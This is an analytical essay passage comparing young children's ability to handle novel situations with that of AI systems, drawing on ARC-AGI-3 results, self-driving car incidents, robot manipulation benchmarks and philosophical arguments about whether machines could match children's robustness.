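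Language models also seem to expect that one cause is enough to produce an effect. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that language-model agents reliably worked out machines that any one blicket could start, but failed on machines that needed a combination. Adults have the same bias, but young children do not. Models might pick it up from text that adults wrote, though the experiment did not test this explanation. The same paper notes that the small models in Dhole's tests improved with size but were still far from revising their ideas flexibly.

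This is one of the better-supported advantages of young children over machines, and they have it over adults too. To match a four-year-old here, a system would have to give less weight to what adults know about ordinary machines. The results for ChatGPT, PaLM and LaMDA are too old to be good evidence about present systems. The 2025 report of a bias is more recent but still predates the leading models of 2026.

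### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a collection of simple computer games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The player therefore starts with less information than in a blicket experiment, where the player knows that the aim is to start the machine.

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action. Depending on the game, the actions may include pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or selecting a cell. The game doesn't advance until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. For example, one key might move a small square to the left, while another has no visible effect until the square touches a wall. The player has to notice this, guess what the game rewards, and plan a series of moves to achieve it. The first level is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and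 later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers tried to rely only on knowledge that the core knowledge hypothesis attributes to infants. They left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also aimed for levels that random key presses would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed the first level to be easier. In one public game, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts.

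The score depends on how many actions a player needs, not just on whether the player wins. For each level it completes, an AI system receives

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system used. A system that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 1, up to a cap. The score for a game is an average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

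Suppose a game has five levels and the system completes only the first two, taking twice as many actions as the baseline. Each of those levels is worth (1/2)² = 0.25, so

game score = (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 5%

If it had completed all five at the same pace, it would have scored 25%. A system can therefore score low either by failing to solve the levels or by solving them slowly. The foundation also stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level, when the level would be worth only about 4%.

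Scores have risen faster on this test than on any other in this comparison of children and machines:

| Date | Model and set-up | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The March figure is from the April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, which gives 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok-4.20. The later figures are from two of the foundation's web pages, *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The claim in the paper's summary, that people can solve every game while the best AI systems score below 1%, was out of date within four months.

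A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, passing it the pictures and carrying out its actions. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with other companies' models, because its standard harness doesn't favour any provider. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with features that OpenAI designed for managing the long record of a game. The 37-point difference suggests that much of what the model lacked in the standard set-up was a good way to keep track of what it had already seen and done, although the model still had to work out each game.

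The credit engineers deserve for such a score depends on what they put into the harness. In March the foundation described one that researchers at Duke University had built after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The engineers' strategy helped only where it happened to fit, much as the First premise predicts. A harness that only organizes a model's memory is a more general aid, and a score of 99.9% across the hidden games could include very few failures of that kind.

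### How new the games were

The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 back, making the hidden ones harder and deliberately different in kind from the public ones. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models, which involves a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the companies' systems. The other 55 are for its competition. The foundation says its official scores are meant to measure developer-aware generalization, so it tries to discount systems prepared specially for these games.

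That condition was easier to meet in March than in September. By September every developer knew that such games existed, how they were controlled and how the foundation scored them. A company could therefore train a model on artificial lookalikes, as the foundation believes happened with its earlier puzzles. Each hidden game was probably still new to both GPT-6 Astra and its developers, but the type of game was not. The March failure and the September success therefore measure slightly different things, and the scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from better general abilities rather than practice.

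In March the foundation argued that reasoning models do well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field. The September scores are hard to reconcile with the first claim unless the models had practised on similar games. The second claim is also doubtful. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) analyses recordings of people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3. They explored and revised their ideas, but they also drew on what they already knew, and the researchers call for future tests that go against familiar expectations. For example, someone who grew up with video games may well try the arrow keys first and expect a second level after the first, even though these particular games are new to them.

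### Who set the human standard

The human scores come from members of the public who played without training or instructions at a testing centre in San Francisco, ten for each game. The foundation accepted a game if at least two of the ten completed every level, and reports that many games had six or more successful players. The statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, and as many as eight of the ten may have failed in some games.

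The baseline for the number of actions is also stricter than an ordinary average. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it and takes a player in the middle or just above it, such as the third of five. It leaves out people who gave up or got stuck, so a system could fall short of this baseline and still do better than most of the visitors.

The standard used to score the games was set without young children, so neither the 0.50% score in March nor the later 62.7% shows whether AI systems are better or worse than a four-year-old at working out a new game. The games require knowledge that infants may have, but players must also concentrate for up to 20 minutes and make plans that combine several rules. Three-year-olds who can't switch from sorting cards by colour to sorting them by shape would probably find the later levels very hard. If so, leading models may already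 be well ahead of young children on these games, but finding out would require testing some children.

Part of the human advantage in March may have come from sight. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an attempt to remake five of the public games with short strings of text in place of coloured grids. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The foundation had argued that models were not held back by difficulty seeing the grid, since the Duke harness let a model solve a game from the same pictures. Both findings can be right, because a good strategy may make up for poor vision. The remade games also only roughly match the originals, whose puzzles are partly about space. Replacing pictures with text removes a difficulty for the model but also takes away something that helps people, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from the model doing better.

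## Vehicles and robots in situations nobody planned for

In the experiments described so far, a researcher chose every block, picture and game. Vehicles on public roads and robots in strangers' kitchens meet situations that nobody planned, including some that no researcher would have thought to stage. This evidence is less tidy because it comes mainly from accident investigations, recall filings and companies' own statements.

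### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving software, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but had difficulty predicting where she would go. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted a path from the object's earlier positions and from a goal typical of its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

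| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
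| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider people crossing where there is no crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it had consistently labelled that person a pedestrian.

Her earlier positions would have shown that she was walking across the road. The car also had room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was about 74 metres away, and it needed only about 42 metres to stop, even with the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

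The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to wait one second before braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and the software did not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked back at the road about a second before impact.

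The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved the woman, but Uber had it switched off during tests because it and Uber's self-driving system could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements with the braking system on, assuming the sensors worked ideally. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The crash fits the First premise well, since the designers left out a kind of situation and the software failed in it. But they could easily have foreseen that situation, because people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and a brick pattern on the median beside the crash site looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. One of Uber's later changes was to make the software keep an object's history when its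 label changes, which is more general than a rule about jaywalkers. The old software lacked something close to infants' expectation that an object will follow a continuous path.

### Stopping and asking for help

Uber's last safeguard was a person in the driver's seat. A robotaxi has no such person, so if its software can't confidently choose what to do, the car can stop and send a request to a remote worker, who provides information or advice but doesn't drive the car.

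This fallback is a kind of robustness because it can work in situations that nobody anticipated. A car can wait for a minute without knowing what a snowman is, as long as it detects its own uncertainty and is somewhere it can safely wait. But it also needs someone to answer, and that became a problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city.

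Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers learn to do, and sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog developed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A Waymo director said at a later hearing that the cars had coped with the early stages of the power cut but that problems arose as it continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

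Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about one stoppage for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, although some of the cars may have stopped elsewhere. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The backlog also affected people trying to get cars moved. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes an emergency dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders.

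A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can appear. Suppose there are N cars, each drives for T minutes between requests, and the remote workers can answer at most c requests a minute. If requests arrive faster than that, the wait, W, grows until the two rates match:

N / (T + W) = c, so W = N/c − T

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars has enough staff to answer 80 requests for help a minute. If each car asks for help after every 20 minutes of driving, the staff receive 50 requests a minute and can keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask after every 5 minutes of driving, the wait rises to 1,000/80 − 5 = 7.5 minutes, and about 600 of the cars are stopped at any moment. If the fleet grew to 2,000 cars with the same staff, the wait would be five minutes even on an ordinary day. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks early in its deployment and is now adapting them to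 the size of its fleet.

The Good–Turing estimate of how often new situations occur would not have predicted this, because it treats cases as independent, and a power cut causes the same problem for a whole fleet at once. The stopped cars can also block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that some robotaxis were doing so. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car separately.

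Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions with less delay when the traffic lights are out. This should help in the next power cut, but a different event that makes every car request help at once could still overwhelm the remote workers.

### School buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it too early.

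*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, explains why some of its cars stopped for a bus and then drove on. The cars had a feature that stops them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature did not cause this problem until a software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software in some cars classified them as being in the way of the bus they had stopped for, and they drove on to clear its path.

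Waymo's engineers had considered school buses, but they did not foresee how one part of their software would respond to a change in another. A change to the system can therefore cause a new failure in a familiar scene.

By 17 November 2025 Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, and it would not suspend service around schools, although the authorities in Texas had asked it to.

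On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

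The car was right to be cautious here, and the person was wrong. Five other vehicles, presumably all with human drivers, also passed the stopped bus, so the incident is poor evidence that machines lack a common sense that people reliably use. It does show that the safety of asking a person depends on getting a correct answer.

The problem may not be over. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

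### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

Sometimes a car recognizes a problem but doesn't stop. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather information and maps to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. This is sensible for safety, but it relies on the engineers' foresight instead of the car's judgement and doesn't make the car any better at dealing with floods.

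The same month, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

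Seven cars could make this mistake on one day because a fleet shares its software. Sharing software also let Waymo send a correction to every car, which it had done by 29 June. But the correction was not enough, and in November California barred the company's cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country and issued the further recall that Rivers describes.

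Waymo's recall over police hand signals followed a collision. A car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. It isn't clear whether the software lost track of the officer or treated the instruction as no longer applying. Either way, the case involves the kind of knowledge that proponents of the argument credit to young children, who understand that a person still exists when out of sight.

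### The safety record

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the company's own figures of 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries and 91% fewer that cause serious injuries. Independent figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety support the same conclusion.

The unusual situations themselves have caused less harm than one might expect. Waymo reported no collisions from either the school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes. That is reassuring, but the incidents were few, and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone may have been partly lucky, so the absence of injuries doesn't show that the behaviour is safe.

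### A child who turns to an adult

A car that stops and signals a remote worker for help is a little like a child who turns to an adult, because both depend on someone else's knowledge and don't have to understand the situation completely. The three- to five-year-olds used a similar strategy when they preferred to watch an adult before trying an unfamiliar puzzle box.

But a child usually has better access to help. A parent is often in the same room, can see what the child is looking at, and has only a few children to watch. The worker in Michigan had to judge a scene in Texas and reply to a narrow question. A child who gets an odd answer can also point at the problem or ask again. Still, an adult's attention is limited too. A nursery teacher couldn't answer 20 children at once during a fire alarm.

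No children took part in these events, so the record can't show whether machines are more or less robust than children. It is more useful for testing the First premise, because it shows that engineers' foresight wasn't enough to prevent failures and wasn't always needed for success. Waymo's engineers had prepared for dark traffic lights, school buses and construction zones, but their cars still failed in some of these situations. The cars also handled some scenes the engineers had never imagined, such as the people leap-frogging through traffic.

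### Robots on unfamiliar ground

Walking robots have done fairly well on unfamiliar ground. In 2022 DARPA described a four-legged robot, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, that could walk over varied real terrain after training only in simulation. It crossed steps covered with slippery leaves without cameras, by sensing the position and movement of its own body.

The method is called rapid motor adaptation. In simulation, the robot practises under many combinations of conditions, such as friction and load. A separate network learns to estimate the effects of those conditions from how the robot's body has just responded to its commands. On real ground, the robot can adjust its steps almost at once, without identifying the surface as leaves, mud or ice.

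Other teams in the programme had similar success. Cassie, a two-legged robot at Oregon State University, learned to walk on a treadmill for several minutes with four kinds of shifting load, such as sloshing liquid. Before training, it fell immediately. University of Utah researchers trained a robot hand in simulation, and it grasped more than 93% of new objects, compared with 78% for existing methods.

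These results show robustness, but mostly of the kind Chollet calls local generalization. Popular Science's *Why DARPA wants its robots to think like kids* gives the example of a robot that stumbles over cinder blocks in simulation and can later step over a fallen log. The log is new, but the balance problem is much the same. The designers didn't have to foresee logs, as long as the simulation covered a wide enough range of obstacles.

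DARPA tested no children alongside the robots, and Adolph's experiments on slopes suggest that infants would not always do better.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Homes are harder, because a robot has to understand what objects are for as well as keep its balance. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The company tested it in homes that were not in its training data, where it did chores such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed. The company reported that the model still often made mistakes.

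This was evidence of progress, since the rooms and many of the objects were new to the robot. But its developers had planned for the chores, and the test did not measure particular kinds of common sense separately.

In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and four other policies, the programs that decide how a robot moves, on eight tasks with a simulated robot arm. They based the tasks partly on Baillargeon's and Piaget's research with infants. The tests used 1,009 indoor scenes, and none of the policies had trained in them.

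| Task | π0.5 | Best of the five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object surrounded by others | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Pick up an object covered by others | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Take an object out of a closed container, such as a drawer | 0% | 0% |
| Pack objects that others surround | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Pack objects that others cover | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Pick up an object by the appropriate part | 19.4% | 26.6% |
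| Stack blocks with larger ones underneath | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Lift the mug that hides a ball | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The tasks were physically possible. The researchers kept only scenes in which a planning program with full information about the scene had succeeded.

Clumsiness explains only some of the failures. In the task that tests whether a robot grasps the appropriate part of an object, a robot told to pick up a hot pan has to hold it by the handle. Success rates roughly doubled when the researchers counted any successful lift, so the robot's control policies could often pick up the pan but held it by the wrong part. Telling the policies explicitly to use the handle made little difference. In cluttered scenes, they often reached for the wrong object, and five or more nearby objects cut their success rates by over half.

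The mug task shows how much a low score can depend on one missing component. The robot briefly sees a ball under one of two raised mugs, the mugs drop, and it then has to lift the one hiding the ball. The policies kept no record of what they had seen, so they could succeed only by luck. The researchers then combined a model that remembered the right mug with a program that grasped it. This system succeeded 28.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the same program grasped a mug chosen at random. Perfect memory should have doubled the random score to about 35%, so most of the remaining failures came from grasping. Infants also remember hidden objects, but none attempted this task, and a young infant could not have lifted the mug.

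Guru and colleagues suspect that training data are the main limitation. All the policies had trained on DROID, a collection of recorded robot movements. In a sample of these recordings, fewer than a fifth had four or more objects close to the target. Three of the policies all succeeded in the same 38 of 1,000 scenes, when only 5.5 such scenes would be expected if their successes were unrelated. Their shared training data could explain this overlap, but some scenes may also be easier for any robot arm. Training a policy on cluttered scenes would be a better test of the explanation.

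Simulation might also make robots look worse than they are. To check this for objects surrounded by clutter, the researchers compared the simulated results with 295 attempts by real robots. The five policies ranked in the same order in both, and the simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.79. This is encouraging evidence that the simulation predicts real performance, but it is limited because it covers only five policies.

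The researchers also asked vision-language models to watch videos of the robots and choose which of five outcomes had occurred, one success and four kinds of failure. The best two models were right only about half the time on average. When the gripper had touched nothing, some of the models often reported contact. A robot that relied on such a model to check its work would often fail to notice that it needed to ask for help.

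## Whether the gap is one of principle

The robots in those tests ran particular programs trained on particular recordings, and later programs may do better. Anyone who claims that no possible machine could match a young child needs an argument that also covers programs nobody has written yet. Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known attempt at such an argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and revised it for decades.

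### Dreyfus's argument

In outline, Dreyfus argued as follows:

1. People cope with everyday situations through bodily skill and a sense of what matters at the moment, without consulting facts and rules.
2. Nobody can turn that skill and that sense of context completely into facts and rules.
3. A computer can do only what facts and rules specify.

Conclusion: a computer cannot cope with everyday situations as people do.

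One of his examples was how far apart people stand when they talk. They move closer in a noisy room and back away from someone with a cough, but hardly anyone could state the rule they follow. Adolph's experiments with slopes also suggest that some knowledge belongs to a bodily skill. If her infants had learned the general fact that steep slopes are dangerous, they should have been able to use it when they began to walk.

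Dreyfus's case against rules was that every rule needs another rule to determine when it applies, and so on without end. McCarthy's rowboat illustrates the problem, and Cyc's history suggests how hard it is in practice. Neither proves the task impossible, but this part of Dreyfus's argument has held up fairly well.

The weak step is the claim about computers, because "rules" can mean two things. A computer running a neural network follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but these aren't rules about snowmen or rowboats. Dreyfus himself pointed out that planets move according to equations without solving them, and he meant that a brain can likewise obey the laws of physics without the person thinking by rules. By the same reasoning, a network can follow the rules of arithmetic and still have a skill that nobody could write down as rules.

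Dreyfus largely accepted that his objection to written rules did not apply to networks, but by 1992 he had raised another. A network has to generalize from its examples as people would, and he thought this might require human needs, emotions and a human-like body. He and his brother Stuart told a story about an army network that seemed to recognize tanks but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Nobody seems to have traced the story to a real experiment, but networks do take such shortcuts.

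Whether a machine needs a body is a question for experiments, and the evidence so far is mixed. DeepSeek V4 Pro has no body, yet it did about as well as adults on pairs of everyday questions that differ by a few words. It learned from text written by people with bodies, so bodily experience may still be necessary, though apparently not the machine's own. But GPT-4o failed to recognize that a ruler can cut a cucumber, which is the sort of mistake Dreyfus would have predicted.

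Even if Dreyfus was right that intelligence requires a body, engineers can build bodies for machines. He allowed that someone might make an intelligent agent from parts sufficiently like those of a human being. His argument therefore applies only to certain kinds of machine and does not show that all AI systems must be less robust than young children.

### The argument from existence

There is also a direct argument that such a machine is possible:

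1. A young child is a physical system.
2. The child copes with at least some situations that are new to it.
3. Evolution produced the child's brain and body without foreseeing anything.

Conclusion: a physical system can cope with new situations even if no designer foresaw them.

Young children show that robustness doesn't always require a designer's foresight. Evolution arguably prepared them, since their ancestors survived a great variety of situations, but that preparation resembles training data more than foresight, and it didn't include recent inventions such as touchscreens.

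The argument from children to machines also assumes that people could build something that works in the relevant way. Someone who thinks the mind isn't physical will reject the argument at the start. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the mind is physical but argues that the brain uses processes no computer can calculate. His evidence is mathematicians' ability to recognize certain truths that a formal system can't prove, which is very different from a toddler's ability to choose between crackers. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated mind would understand nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. His objection matters a great deal for consciousness, but robustness concerns what a system does, so a car that drove sensibly past the snowman would be robust whether or not it understood anything.

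The argument therefore makes a strong case that a machine as robust as a child is possible, unless one rejects its assumptions about the mind. It does not show that such a machine is practical to build, or that present methods will produce one. Evolution acted on an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Today's networks resemble brains only loosely, so a child's abilities are little evidence of what more training on text would achieve.

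### Turing's child machine and Brooks's goals

In 1950, Turing proposed simulating a child's mind and then educating it, rather than trying to simulate an adult's. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) uses this passage to introduce its own attempt. Turing divided the problem into the mind's state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

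Turing expected the first child machines to be poor, and compared the search for better ones to evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this search would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found a weakness could probably think of a change to correct it. Unlike Dreyfus, he did not think the machine needed a human-like body. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow.

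In a 2018 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that researchers aim for the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Assigning a different age to each ability is sensible because progress has been so uneven. Current language models can discuss subjects far beyond a four-year-old, while the robot policies that Guru and colleagues tested in simulation almost never stacked blocks successfully. But Brooks's list concerns ordinary competence, so a machine could achieve all four goals in familiar surroundings and still fail easily in unfamiliar ones.

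Brooks's earlier work also shows that having a body is not enough. From the 1980s he built insect-like robots that reacted directly to sensor readings, without an internal description of the world. Dreyfus welcomed this as an advance but complained that each robot responded only to fixed features of its surroundings, whatever the context.

Researchers who think the gap can be closed disagree about how much to build into a machine before training it, and about what its training should consist of.

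### Built-in knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and the psychologist Gary Marcus think a machine needs more built in than most neural networks have. Spelke's core knowledge hypothesis suggests what to include, such as the expectation that objects continue to exist. Tenenbaum would add something like a video game engine, which he thinks people use to simulate roughly what is about to happen. Marcus argues that even systems said to learn from scratch have a lot built in. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, taught itself to play, but its engineers had given it a method for searching through possible moves.

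Some of the best evidence for inborn expectations comes from animals, because researchers can control everything the animals see. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara described chicks they had raised alone with one small object. When the object disappeared, the chicks looked for it behind a screen big enough to hide it rather than one that was too small. They had very little experience from which to learn this.

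Brenden Lake, Tenenbaum and a colleague found evidence that such knowledge helps machines when they designed a program to recognize unfamiliar handwritten characters. As Gopnik explains in Smithsonian magazine, they gave it a general model of how people draw, one stroke after another. From a single example of a character, the program could infer the likely strokes and recognize the character or draw it again. In results published in 2015, it made errors about 3% of the time when picking the matching character from 20 candidates, compared with about 4.5% for people.

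Gopnik objects that programmers have to build so much in first. A model of pen strokes does not help with a snowman, so the designers' foresight again limits what the system can do. The account would be more convincing if a small set of built-in assumptions helped in many kinds of situations.

### Active and social learning

Gopnik puts more weight on how children learn. In her 2019 essay she called them active learners, who experiment through play, and social learners, who judge how far to trust what other people tell them. She suggested giving machines curiosity and letting them interact with the world.

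According to a John Templeton Foundation article, she also rejects the usual picture of current AI as a golem, the clay creature of legend that escapes its maker's control. She prefers the folk tale of stone soup, in which strangers promise to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. In AI, the ingredients are the text, pictures and corrections that people contribute. In her latest essay on the subject, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) uses both stories and adds a third, about a digital child, to explain what AI still can't do. HowTheLightGetsIn's *human minds are not machines*, a summary of one of her talks, describes large models as a cultural technology like writing or print, and people as explorers who learn by "experimenting, playing, and caring".

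An experiment with kittens shows that activity can matter even when the view is the same. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein let one kitten in each pair walk around inside a patterned drum while a linked carriage carried the other along the same path. The kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight, but the carried kittens did not, and they failed to avoid an apparent drop until they had been free to move around for a while. Children's skill with blicket detectors that need a combination of blocks is more relevant evidence, since the children chose their own tests.

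However, a machine can choose its own actions and still not learn as children do. The trial-and-error programs in the blicket experiments chose theirs and did poorly. Gopnik's 2019 remark that AI systems passively soak up data was already untrue of AlphaZero, which she discusses in the same essay, and it is even less true of today's agents. She needs to specify what kind of exploration explains the difference between children and machines.

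### Learning the physical world from video

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks machines should learn a model of the physical world by predicting what happens in video, and then use it to plan. V-JEPA follows this proposal, and its successor, V-JEPA 2, provides some of the best evidence for it. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. In 2025 Meta reported that it could control a robot arm in unfamiliar laboratories, and that it picked up and placed new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

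LeCun also disputes the idea that children learn from very little. He assumes that a child's eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

By his estimate, this is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The figure overstates what a child can learn from, because what a child sees usually changes little from one moment to the next. Blind children are a more serious problem for any account that relies on vision, because they acquire language and a good deal of common sense without it, although they have touch and hearing. Most models also did poorly on IntPhys 2, which shows that predicting video had not yet produced reliable physical expectations in 2025.

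### More data and computation

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, drew a different conclusion from the history of AI in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods using ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, where researchers had tried to build in their knowledge of the subject and large-scale search or learning had then outperformed their systems.

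The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 is consistent with Sutton's view, although some of it came from better ways of managing a model's memory. The main objection is that more data of the same kind can leave a shortcut in place, as the photographs of cows on grass showed. People have also produced only a limited amount of good text and captioned pictures. Sutton himself doesn't think imitating text is enough. In recent years he has argued that machines must learn from the results of their own actions, which brings him closer to Gopnik than the usual contrast between them suggests.

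### Models trained on children's own video

Researchers can test parts of these accounts by giving a model the same sights and sounds that a child receives. If scale explains the gap, an ordinary network should learn little from so small a sample. If models lack the right built-in structure, adding it should help even with the same data. If children depend on acting and on other people, a model that only receives sights and sounds should still fall short.

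Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BabyVLM-V2*, trained a vision-language model on recordings from cameras that three infants wore on their heads for about two hours a week, from 6 to 32 months of age. They took their tests from a set that psychologists use with children up to three and a half, replaced most of the drawings with objects from the infants' videos, and then made a second version of them from videos that adults had recorded. The paper gives one set of scores for its own model in the text and another in its tables.

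| | Tests made from infants' video | Tests made from adults' video |
|---|---|---|
| The model, according to the text | 55.2% | 41.1% |
| The model, according to the tables | 63.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Adults | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Guessing | 31.8% | 31.8% |

In both sets, the model learned something, but the change to adults' video removed roughly half or more of its advantage over guessing. The model also did little better than chance on two kinds of task that the researchers had left out of its final training. They describe the model as far from infants' ability to generalize, but they don't yet have children's scores on these tests.

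The model correctly identified which of two pictures contained more of an object 99.7% of the time when identical objects were pasted on a black background, but only 60.5% of the time with natural scenes. This suggests that it used a shortcut, possibly comparing the amount of black in the pictures. Its final training also included thousands of worked examples of most tasks, which infants don't get.

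Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much better results by changing how the model learns. They used 868 hours of video from *The BabyView dataset* (2024), another collection of recordings from children's head cameras. Their model sees one full frame of a video and a tenth of a later frame, less than half a second apart, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. The full frame shows what things look like, and the visible patches of the later frame show how they have moved. The model therefore has to learn to separate appearance from movement.

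The researchers then get answers from the model by making a small change to its input:

answer = summary of the difference between prediction(*x*) and prediction(*x* with a small change)

To find the outline of a cup without using labeled cups, for example, researchers shift one patch of the cup and see what else the model predicts will move. Whatever moves with the patch probably belongs to the same object.

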